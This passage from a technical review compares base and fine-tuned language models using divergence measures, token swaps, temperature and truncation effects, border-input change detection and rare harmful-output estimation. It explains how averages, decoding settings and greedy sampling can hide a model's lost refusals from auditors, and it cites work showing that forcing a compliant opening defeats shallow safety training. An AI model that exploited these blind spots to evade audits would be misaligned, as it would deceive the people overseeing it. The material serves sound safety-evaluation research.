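For comparison, the team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B with supervised learning on 42,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and the changes were spread throughout the response. *Sparse but Critical* correctly concludes that sparsity is not a general feature of fine-tuning, but it is less clear that the supervised method itself causes the denser changes. The supervised model was also learning to imitate another company's model, while the reinforcement learning models were learning from their own text. Either the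 training method or the source of the text could explain the result.

### Swapping tokens between the models

A high JS shows that two models disagree at a position. It doesn't show that the disagreement affects anything a user cares about, and some high-divergence positions turn out to be mere formatting. The Qwen team tested this with an experiment they call cross-sampling:

1. The base model starts writing an answer, and before each token the software computes JS between the two models.
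2. If JS is above a threshold, the reinforcement learning model chooses the token. Otherwise the base model chooses it.
3. After a fixed number of these interventions, the base model finishes the answer alone.

In the reverse experiment, the reinforcement learning model generates the text, but the base model supplies the tokens at high-JS positions. The next table gives the number of tokens that had to change before one model reached roughly the other's accuracy.

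| Competition and model | Direction of swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL text | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base tokens into RL text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
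| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL text | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base tokens into RL text | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

These counts leave out interventions where both models happened to pick the same token. With those included, the figure of 3.86% becomes 7.58%.

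This evidence is causal because the experimenters kept the problems and the main model the same and changed only which model chose the token at selected positions. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from those choices and the text that followed them. Inserting the reinforcement learning model's choices into the base model's text produces the gain, and replacing them with the base model's choices in the reinforcement learning model's text removes it. The small disagreements at all the other positions contribute little.

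On AIME 2025, the mixture of SimpleRL and the base model scored just over 14%, against 12.7% for SimpleRL alone. The Qwen team suggest that the mixture may avoid some of the fine-tuned model's mistakes. But the gap is only about 12 correct answers out of 960 (32 answers to each of 30 problems), which could easily be chance.

The percentages also depend on the thresholds, which the team set separately for each experiment. They ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 for Qwen2.5-32B, and one experiment on a Mistral model used 0.002, so 3.86% is not a constant of reinforcement learning. Nobody could have predicted the success of the swaps from the threshold alone. *Sparse but Critical* uses the chain rule to show that, with a threshold on KL, the KL from the mixture to the reinforcement learning model is at most the threshold multiplied by the number of positions not swapped. With a threshold of 0.03 and 900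 such positions, the limit is 27 nats, which is too loose to guarantee that the mixture behaves like the reinforcement learning model.

The experiment shows that the high-JS positions matter as a group, but does not identify which ones matter most. Accuracy rose gradually as the team allowed more swaps, so the gain seems to come from many small decisions. Most of the base model's substitutes looked sensible, and a human reader would often have called the two tokens interchangeable, but the substitutes still led to faulty reasoning. An auditor who dismissed high-JS differences that looked like synonyms could therefore miss some of the changes that mattered.

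In another experiment, the team changed the training to give more weight either to tokens whose probabilities had just changed a lot or to tokens whose probabilities had hardly changed. Average accuracy over three competitions was 42.5% with ordinary DAPO, 45.1% with the first weighting and 44.9% with the second. The team take this as support for the idea that a few targeted tokens drive improvement, but emphasising the opposite tokens worked about as well, so the cross-sampling results are much better evidence for it.

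All of this evidence comes from mathematics. A 1,000-token solution has many points where the reasoning can go right or wrong, whereas a refusal may depend on a single word. To show the same thing for safety, someone would have to run the swaps on harmful requests and count the harmful answers.

### New candidates or a new order

JS also can't distinguish a shift in probability between two tokens that were already likely from a new token becoming likely, but top-k overlap can help. At positions where JS exceeded 0.1, the SimpleRL model and the base model shared more than 80% of their top k tokens for every k from 2 upwards, and overlap under DAPO was slightly lower. Overlap was much lower at k = 1 because the first choice often changed, but the new first choice was among the base model's top three tokens more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL.

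Supervised fine-tuning gave lower overlap and promoted more tokens from outside the top three. Overlap therefore complements JS by indicating whether training mostly reordered the existing candidates or brought in new ones.

Top-10 overlap does not show how unlikely a promoted token was under the base model. At high-JS positions, about 5% of the fine-tuned model's top-ranked tokens under DAPO had a base probability below 0.01, compared with almost none under SimpleRL. A token that rises from below 1% to first place is a large change in behaviour at that position, but it lowers top-10 overlap by at most 10 percentage points, and not at all if the token was already in the base model's top ten.

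Five percent of high-JS positions can also be many tokens. In the DAPO cross-sampling runs on AIME 2025, JS exceeded 0.1 at an average of 326 positions per answer. If 5% of those were promotions of this kind, each answer would contain about 16. The Qwen team suggest that these rare promotions may be important for better reasoning, since they are more common in the stronger model. An auditor looking for newly acquired harmful behaviour would want a list of them, which an average overlap of 80% or 90% doesn't provide.

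Overlap can also exaggerate a change. With the stricter DAPO setting, some of the smaller model's third-ranked tokens came from far down the base model's list. But the smaller model gave nearly all the probability to its first one or two tokens, so its third-ranked token may hardly ever have appeared in its output.

### The first tokens of a response

Average JS was highest near the beginning of a response, fell through the middle, and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied widely and could have large changes anywhere.

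An earlier and better-known paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers and found that the KL divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens. The paper argued that safety training had mainly taught the models how to begin a refusal. When a reply was forced to open compliantly, much of the protection disappeared.

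An early peak in divergence is weak evidence that fine-tuning has changed a model's refusals, because training that isn't about safety can also produce one. In its mathematics results, *Sparse but Critical* found higher divergence near the start after both reinforcement learning recipes and after supervised fine-tuning. A model chooses its general approach in the opening, so many kinds of training may affect it. The two findings also measure position on different scales. The Qwen team plotted it as a fraction of the response, and the first 1% of a 3,000-token solution is 30 tokens, which is longer than many refusals.

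In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured KL only at the first token of the answer. They fine-tuned Llama models on factual questions about places, then tested whether the models could still recall facts that the base model had known well. To compute KL, they took the fine-tuned model's ten highest logits for the first token, looked up the same ten tokens in the base model, rescaled both sets to sum to 1, and calculated KL(fine-tuned‖base). They limited the comparison to these ten tokens because the base model often begins with a filler word such as "the" or "a", and fine-tuning teaches it to answer directly. In a comparison of the full distributions, that change of style could obscure any change in knowledge.

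For Llama 3 8B, this KL fell as the training set grew from 60 examples to 240, then rose again. It rose most when the examples contained facts unknown to the base model. Recall fell as KL rose. After training on 1,920 examples, the model trained on unknown facts recalled 83.5% of the well-known ones, compared with 93.2% for the model trained on known facts. Ye and colleagues describe the correlation as strong, but their evidence is a comparison of two sets of plotted curves for one model.

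As with other rescaled lists, the result can miss a large change. Suppose the base model starts its answer with "the" 75% of the time, "Paris" 20% and "Lyon" 5%, and fine-tuning changes this to "Paris" 80% and "Lyon" 20%. If only "Paris" and "Lyon" are on the fine-tuned model's list, both models have rescaled probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the measured KL is zero, while the KL between the full distributions is 1.39 nats. For Ye and colleagues' purpose, zero is arguably the better answer, because fine-tuning hasn't changed how likely the model is to name Paris rather than Lyon as the capital.

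If the token is "Sorry", the first word of a refusal, instead of "the", the KL is still zero even though the model has stopped refusing. A list of the fine-tuned model's most likely tokens can include a behaviour the model has gained, but it will often leave out one it has lost. Ye and colleagues also chose questions and wordings for which the answer comes near the beginning of the response. That makes the first token informative about factual recall, but measuring only that token could miss a model that opens politely and gives dangerous advice in its third sentence.

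### Average KL as a predictor of forgetting

The argument so far is that averages conceal where a model has changed, but they might still predict how its behaviour changes overall. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes the strongest claim of this kind. It studies catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task, and concludes that KL(base‖fine-tuned), measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets.

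Researchers used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train the chat model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, covering skills such as common sense, programming and following instructions. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged the old skills less. A quadratic function of the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

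Testing many possible predictors on language models would have taken a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version. They first trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones, and counted any digit of the right parity as correct. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many different sets of probabilities therefore solve the task perfectly, and some are much closer to the original network's than others. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. In this toy version, the curve's R² was 0.96.

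They compared KL(base‖fine-tuned) with several alternatives, all in the toy setting:

| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖base) | 0.93 |
| TV | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between the output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in the network's internal activations (two versions) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in the weights (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

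L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared probability differences. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test JS or Wasserstein distance.

A calculation suggests why KL(base‖fine-tuned) does well. The original network had learned to spread its answers evenly over the five correct digits. Suppose fine-tuning teaches it to say 0 for every even number, leaving a probability of 0.1% on each of the other four even digits, and further training cuts each of these to 0.01%. TV rises only from 0.796 to 0.800, while KL(base‖fine-tuned) rises from 3.9 to 5.8 nats. KL(base‖fine-tuned) keeps rising as training pushes the old options towards zero, even after TV has levelled off. This can't be the full explanation, because KL(fine-tuned‖base) also levels off in this example, at about 1.6 nats, and its R² was still 0.93.

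The toy network has only ten possible outputs, so it is also a poor guide to which measure would perform best on a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The gap between 0.96 and 0.93 is small, and the theory in *RL's Razor* concerns the direction that came second, KL(fine-tuned‖base). Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that reinforcement learning converges to the model with the lowest KL in this direction among those that succeed at the task. They attribute this to the model training on text it already had some chance of writing, so each update only shifts probability among its existing options.

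In an experiment that went beyond correlation, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the toy network least. When they used those labels for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's results. The source of the training labels therefore mattered more than the method. This makes it more plausible that the dense changes the Qwen team found after supervised fine-tuning came partly from DeepSeek's text.

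The R² of 0.71 for language models leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors average to zero. But the errors of any ordinary least-squares curve with a constant term average to zero, so a zero average can't show whether they come from noise or from something KL misses.

### Where the prediction breaks down

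Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, repeated the comparison with different models and tasks. They also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and they attribute this to its use of the model's own text. A KL penalty doesn't seem to be the reason, because removing it made little difference in most of their experiments.

Across 18 runs with two small chat models, KL(base‖fine-tuned) had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between training methods, since the six reinforcement learning runs had both low KL and little forgetting. Recalculating from the published figures without those runs gives a correlation of 0.37 among the 12 supervised runs.

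The supervised runs came in pairs. In each pair, one model learned from the base model's own correct answers and the other from the answers of a much larger Llama model. In four of the six pairs, the model with the higher KL forgot less. These are some of the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

| Training task | Method | KL(base‖fine-tuned) | Average drop on other tasks, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
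| General knowledge (MMLU) | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Supervised, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Supervised, larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Supervised, larger model's answers | 47.8 | 6.2 |

The last row has 16 times the KL of the second but less than half the forgetting. That comparison is a little unfair, because the KL values appear to be totals over whole responses, and the two tasks need responses of different lengths. But the second and third rows share a task and a set of prompts, and the one with the higher KL still has less forgetting. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so sampling error may explain some of the mismatch between KL and forgetting.

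A second replication gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured per-token KL on the training data for two chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. KL had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on the KUP dataset, but the correlation was often negative on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Neither result is strong, because each combination of model and dataset had only six runs, and a correlation across six points has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

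The evidence fits a modest version of the claim. Average KL separates runs that barely changed a model from runs that changed it a lot, and the models that barely changed forget less. Among runs that changed a model substantially, average KL doesn't reliably show which did more damage.

### Safety changes behind a small average

Losing a programming skill is different from losing the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Shenfeld and colleagues tested truthfulness but not refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, because earlier research had shown that fine-tuning often erodes safety, but they averaged the safety scores with scores for mathematics and other skills. Their Qwen model with a KL of 3.0 dropped 14 percentage points. It may have become less safe, but we can't tell from the average whether it did or only got worse at mathematics.

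These measurements also can't establish that a model is safe. The data-processing inequality limits how much any behaviour can change, but only on the prompts used to compute the KL. A model fine-tuned on mathematics could have a KL of zero on every mathematics problem and still have stopped refusing requests for weapons. Shenfeld and colleagues' law connects the new task to the old ones because of how neural networks happen to learn, and they acknowledge that they don't know why it holds. The law may well fail for behaviours that depend on a few weights or a few prompts.

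Even if the evaluation set includes harmful requests, the average KL per token can be tiny. Suppose a base model refuses such requests 95% of the time and its fine-tuned version refuses them 5% of the time. Suppose also that the first word of the reply determines whether the model refuses, and that the two models continue identically after the same first word. The KL at that word is 2.65 nats in either direction. Over a 500-token response, this averages 0.0053 nats per token, less than half of what Prasad and colleagues measured for a fine-tuned model that had only learned to state fewer falsehoods.

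If harmful requests make up 1% of the prompts and nothing else has changed, the overall average is 0.000053 nats per token. In Price and colleagues' experiment, two programs serving the same weights differed by about 25 times that amount. An almost complete loss of refusals would therefore be invisible in the average, but obvious in the first token of the replies to harmful requests.

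## How temperature and truncation change the result

Decoding settings, like averaging over prompts, can hide a change in refusals. They can also make a trivial change look large. Two researchers could compare the same models on the same prompts and get very different divergence values because one used temperature 1 and the whole vocabulary while the other used a finished product's settings.

### Lower temperatures hide rare tokens

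At temperature T, the probability of token i is

P_T(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. Suppose that at temperature 1 a harmful token has a probability of 0.0001 and three other tokens have about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful token's probability falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 340,000 at a temperature of 0.7, and to about one in 38 million at 0.5. At 1.5 it rises to about one in 660.

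The next table applies this to the three single-position changes from earlier. In the second and third, the everyday tokens have probabilities in the same ratio as here, 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.2.

| Change | Measure | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms swapped | KL, either direction | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Synonyms swapped | TV | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
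| Harmful token gained | KL(fine-tuned‖base) | 0.0000006 | 0.000046 | 0.00105 | 0.010 |
| Harmful token gained | TV | 0.00000003 | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 |
| Refusal token lost | KL(base‖fine-tuned) | 0.0047 | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.16 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 doubles the KL for the synonyms and divides the KL for the harmful token by 23. The synonyms' KL is 77 times the harmful token's at temperature 1, about 3,600 times at 0.7, and 3.6 times at 1.5. JS moves in the same directions as TV. Temperature also affects a two-sample test on text, because 10,000 draws would contain the harmful token about once on average at temperature 1 but would have only a 3% chance of containing it at 0.7.

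Changing the temperature doesn't affect top-k overlap, because the tokens stay in the same order. The largest log-ratio grows as the temperature falls, because it isn't weighted by the token's low probability. For the harmful token, it rises from 11.5 at temperature 1 to 23 at 0.5.

Comparing models at a high temperature brings out rare behaviour, but it also brings out everything else that is rare, including nonsense. If the vocabulary also contains 100,000 nonsense tokens with a probability of one in a billion each, their total probability is 0.01% at temperature 1 and about 7% at 1.5.

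### Truncation can erase a change or exaggerate it

Top-p truncation at 0.95 would remove the harmful token, because the three everyday tokens account for more than 95% of the probability. This setting keeps a token with a probability of 0.0001 only if that token and all less likely tokens add up to more than 5%, which takes more than 500 tokens. Once the harmful token is removed from both models' distributions, KL, JS and TV are all exactly zero, because the remaining tokens have the same relative probabilities in both.

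Truncation can also exaggerate a small difference between the models when a token falls just inside one model's cut-off and just outside the other's. Suppose the base model gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.71 and 0.19, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.69 and 0.21. With top-p at 0.7, the base model keeps only the first token. The fine-tuned model keeps both, and rescaling raises their probabilities to 0.77 and 0.23.

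| Measure | Full distributions | After top-p truncation at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(fine-tuned‖base), nats | 0.0013 | infinite |
| KL(base‖fine-tuned), nats | 0.0013 | 0.27 |
| JS, nats | 0.0003 | 0.089 |
| TV | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 50% |

A Wasserstein distance would also stay finite, as long as the distance between any two tokens is finite.

The figures in the last column are correct. At this setting, the fine-tuned model produces the second token 23% of the time and the base model never does, but the cut-off causes nearly all of that difference. The TV would be zero with top-p at 0.65 and 0.022 with top-p at 0.75.

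Price and colleagues found the same problem when they compared servers running identical weights. When both servers kept only the top 5 tokens, responses containing a token that one server had cut off contributed 0.73 of the total TV of 0.86. When both kept the top 100, these responses contributed 0.06, while ordinary differences in probability contributed 0.39, up from 0.13. The total was still falling at 100 tokens, so Price and colleagues decline to estimate the TV without truncation.

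### Comparing the models as deployed or in full

A researcher can apply the product's temperature and truncation to both models before computing a divergence, or compare their full distributions at temperature 1.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, chose the first option. They trained three chat models on 12 tasks, such as always answering in German or giving bad medical advice. They then made hybrids, in which one version of a model continued from the other version's KV cache, its stored intermediate results for earlier tokens. To see which version a hybrid resembled, they averaged two KL divergences over the answer and computed

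score = KL(hybrid‖base) / ( KL(hybrid‖base) + KL(hybrid‖fine-tuned) )

A score of 0 means the hybrid matches the base model, and 1 means it matches the fine-tuned model. Loos and Eberle sampled text at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p at 0.9, and they applied the same settings to the distributions before computing KL so that tokens the hybrid never samples wouldn't affect the score.

Loos and Eberle also avoided infinite values by restricting all three distributions to the hybrid's top-p set, instead of using a separate set for each model. Every token in that set has nonzero probability under all three. However, a token the hybrid has stopped producing may drop out of the comparison even if the base model still favours it, so this method is better suited to finding behaviour gained than behaviour lost. They warn that the score may not match a model's behaviour, and they measured behaviour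 separately by sampling 20 responses to each prompt.

*Sparse but Critical* truncated at top-p 0.7 for a similar reason, since the Qwen team planned to swap tokens between models at that setting. They checked that the changes remained sparse at 0.8 and 0.9. They didn't truncate on the models' training data, because training had sampled without truncation. But the JS of 0.089 in the example above would have exceeded all but the highest of their thresholds for swapping a token in Qwen2.5-32B, so some of their swaps may have been at positions where fine-tuning had barely changed the probabilities.

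Comparing models with their deployed decoding settings describes what users receive today, but leaves out thousands of tokens that those settings never produce. Comparing the full distributions is useful because decoding settings are much easier to change than weights. Many interfaces let users choose the temperature, and anyone who downloads a model can switch truncation off. The model still assigns some probability to the harmful token that top-p removed, and at a temperature of 1.5 the token would appear once in 660 attempts.

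A safety audit should start by comparing the models' full distributions. Comparing the models under the deployed settings then takes little extra compute, because temperature and truncation act on logits that the researcher has already computed. Those logits are enough to compute a divergence at each prefix, but a response-level KL under the deployed settings also needs prefixes that the first model generated under those settings.

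### Greedy decoding

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which gives the top token a probability of 1. At any prefix, KL, JS and TV are then all zero if the two models have the same top token. Otherwise, TV is 1, JS is ln 2 and KL is infinite in both directions.

Greedy decoding can hide a large change in behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of a refusal from 99.9% to 51%. Both models refuse every time under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 the fine-tuned model answers almost half the time. In Angell and colleagues' tests of a Llama model, greedy decoding missed nearly all the requests that the model answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples.

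Greedy decoding can also turn a negligible change into the largest possible one. If two tokens have probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, and fine-tuning swaps them, TV is 0.002 at temperature 1 but 1 under greedy decoding. The two responses then continue from different prefixes, so the rest of the text may differ.

### Border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues make use of this instability in their text-only test for changes in a model. They call a prompt a border input if two or more tokens tie for first place. To explain why such prompts are so sensitive, they consider a very small change in the weights. Let dᵢ be the resulting change in token i's logit. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) then satisfies

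SNR² = (variance of dᵢ over tokens sampled from the model) / T²

Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for small changes and large samples, the error rate of the best possible test depends on the model only through the SNR. For a tiny change, the KL divergence in either direction is about half of SNR². If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance of the logit changes is zero and there is nothing to detect.

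With only two plausible tokens, of probability p and 1 − p, the formula becomes

SNR² = p(1 − p) × (d₁ − d₂)² / T²

When the tokens are tied, p(1 − p)/T² is 0.25 at temperature 1, 25 at 0.1 and 2,500 at 0.01. When one token leads by a single logit, it is 0.20 at temperature 1, 0.005 at 0.1 and effectively zero at 0.01. Chauvin and colleagues describe a phase transition in which, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to infinity if there is a tie (for almost any direction of weight change) and to zero if there is a single leader.

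In theory, two logits should almost never be exactly equal. Chauvin and colleagues nevertheless found many ties in practice, which they attribute to rounding and to noise on the servers. This makes border inputs easy to find without access to weights or logits:

1. Send many very short prompts to the model, three times each, at the lowest available temperature.
2. Keep the prompts that produce more than one first token. Three attempts will reveal an even two-way tie 75% of the time.
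3. Sample each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each token appears.
4. To check for a change later, sample five of the prompts three times each and average the TV between the old and new frequencies.

Using several prompts matters because a single one is unreliable. Even if the model has not changed, a prompt with two equally likely next tokens will give the same token three times in a row 25% of the time.

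On the nine open models in the TinyChange benchmark, 20,000 candidate prompts per model yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs. At $2.20 a year, the test based on these inputs reached an AUC of 0.90, while the next-best text-only method, the Hamming test at temperature 0, reached 0.61.

Chauvin and colleagues also searched for border inputs on 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. With 1,000 candidate prompts, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. The share was 78% when they used 2,000 prompts and included models that write out their reasoning first. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so these figures may not apply to the most expensive models. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this made the first token invisible.

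Border inputs are largely specific to one model. A prompt that was a border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times higher odds than other prompts of being one on another endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times higher odds when the other endpoint served a different model. This makes border inputs useful as an alarm for model changes, because replacing the model will usually break the tie.

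The test can't identify which behaviour changed or which prompts bring it out, because each prompt is a single random token and the test reads only the first word of the reply. It is also a poor measure of the size of the change. The tester chooses the prompts and temperature at which a tiny shift in the weights produces the largest possible TV, so this TV isn't comparable with one measured on ordinary prompts.

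### How much refusals vary between runs

A model can also be almost equally likely to refuse a harmful request or comply with it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four chat models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses in total. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. The next table gives the same share across the five seeds at a single temperature.

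| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The labels varied even at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Larsen attributes this to numerical noise and to the judge, which alone accounts for at least 9 of the 81 inconsistent requests for Qwen 2.5. When Larsen used a different judge for Llama, the share of inconsistent requests across all 20 responses rose from 27.3% to 32%.

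These figures give a noise floor for refusals. Larsen's consistency scores imply that if Llama answered every request twice at temperature 1, the two labels would differ for roughly 10–15% of requests. Comparing one response from a base model with one from its fine-tuned version could therefore show about 100 changed labels across the 876 requests, even if fine-tuning had done nothing. Many of these changes would cancel out in the overall refusal rate, so comparing rates is safer than comparing labels request by request.

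The instability varied widely with the subject of the request. For Llama, 89.3% of the 112 requests involving copyright fell below Larsen's stability threshold of 80% agreement among the 20 responses, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. A different mix of requests could therefore give a very different average.

Higher temperatures made the labels less consistent, but they did not make the models more compliant on average. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as answering. Another possible reason is that changes in opposite directions can offset each other in the average. If the first word determines whether a model refuses, raising the temperature moves its refusal rate on each request towards 50%. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time at temperature 1 would refuse it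 95.5% of the time at 1.5, but it would refuse more often on a request that it usually answers.

Temperature also affects how large a change in refusals appears. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, fine-tuning raises the probability of answering a harmful request from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase. At 0.5, the probability rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000, a hundredfold increase, though both probabilities are much smaller. At 1.5, it rises from 1.0% to 4.5%.

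*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) places more emphasis on the risks of high temperatures, and cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues in which changing the decoding settings alone substantially increased harmful responses. This need not contradict Larsen's average, since the chance of at least one harmful response can rise even while the average rate falls. As a safeguard, the paper proposes that the software first generate the start of a greedy response. If that is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise the software starts again and samples at the high temperature. With this gate, a model whose probability of refusing had fallen from 99.9% to 51% would still refuse every time, but at 49% the gate would stop protecting it. The decline would be visible in the full logits long before it changed the deployed product's responses.

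Larsen recommends one sample per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For Llama, a single response agreed with the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen's advice suits someone who wants to know how a model usually responds, but if a model complies with a request 1% of the time, three samples will contain no compliant response 97% of the time.

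### Settings to report

Price and colleagues recommend stating the response length, truncation and serving setup with any distance between models. In a separate run of their server comparison, TV was 0.54 at 500 tokens and 0.68 at 2,000. A comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version needs a few more details:

- The temperature, top-k and top-p settings for each model, and the order in which the software applies them. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 followed by top-p at 0.85 leaves two tokens, but the reverse order leaves all three.
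- Whether the researcher truncated the distributions before computing the divergence and, if so, whether each model used its own set of tokens or both used the same one.
- Which model wrote the prefixes, and with what settings.
- The number of prompts, samples per prompt and random seeds.
- The system prompt, the serving program and the batch size.
- For refusals or other behaviours, the judge and how often it contradicts itself on the same text.

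## Estimating how often rare harmful outputs occur

If a tester fixes the prompts, decoding settings and judge, then finds no harmful output in 10,000 responses from a fine-tuned model, they still know little about how often the model produces it. Comparing that rate with the base model's is even harder.

### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

If a harmful response has probability p, the chance that n independent samples contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np). This falls to about 5% when np reaches 3, so after n clean samples the 95% upper confidence bound on the harmful response rate is about 3/n. Ten thousand clean samples are therefore consistent with a rate of one in 3,300. At that rate, a model that answers a million queries a day could produce about 300 harmful responses daily.

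Telling two low rates apart takes far more samples. Suppose the base model's rate is 1 in 10,000 and the fine-tuned model's is 2 in 10,000, and a tester draws n responses from each. The difference between the two measured rates has a variance of about (0.0001 + 0.0002)/n. To detect the change with 80% power at the usual threshold of 0.05, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power):

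0.0001 = 2.8 × √(0.0003/n), so n ≈ 235,000

With 235,000 responses from each model, the tester should expect about 24 harmful ones from the base model and 47 from the fine-tuned one. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the rate, so detecting a rise from one in a million to two in a million takes about 23.5 million responses per model.

### Why the full probabilities don't settle it

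Someone with both models' logits can read the probability of a very unlikely token without ever sampling it, which looks like a way around the problem. But harm is a property of a whole response. A reply that begins with "Sure" may turn into a lecture on why the request is dangerous, and one that begins with a warning may go on to give the instructions. The quantity the tester wants is a sum:

P(harm | x) = Σ P(y | x), over every harmful response y

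Each term is easy to compute, but there are too many to add up. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that GPT-2, a small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences. A full-vocabulary divergence can put an upper limit on how far the harmful share has risen, but it can't show whether that share rose at all, because it adds up changes in both harmful and harmless wordings.

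Scoring one typical harmful sentence takes less compute than estimating how often any harmful output occurs, and can substitute for it. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this for most of their experiments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), and acknowledge that it misses outputs that give the same instructions with the words in a different order.

### What 10,000 samples per request reveal

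The direct approach is to sample many outputs, as Angell and colleagues did with their 313 harmful requests. The table gives results for all five of their models.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
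| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. The same could happen with a base model and its fine-tuned version.

The last column doesn't measure the rate of harm, because a request that gets one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one that gets 5,000. The rates for individual requests are also less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048% to 0.18%.

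### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, importance sampling. The tester samples from a second model, called the proposal, which produces harmful answers more often than the model under study. In their work the proposal is a less safe version of the same model. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it. If P is the original model, Q is the proposal, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, then for k samples from Q

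estimated rate = (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)

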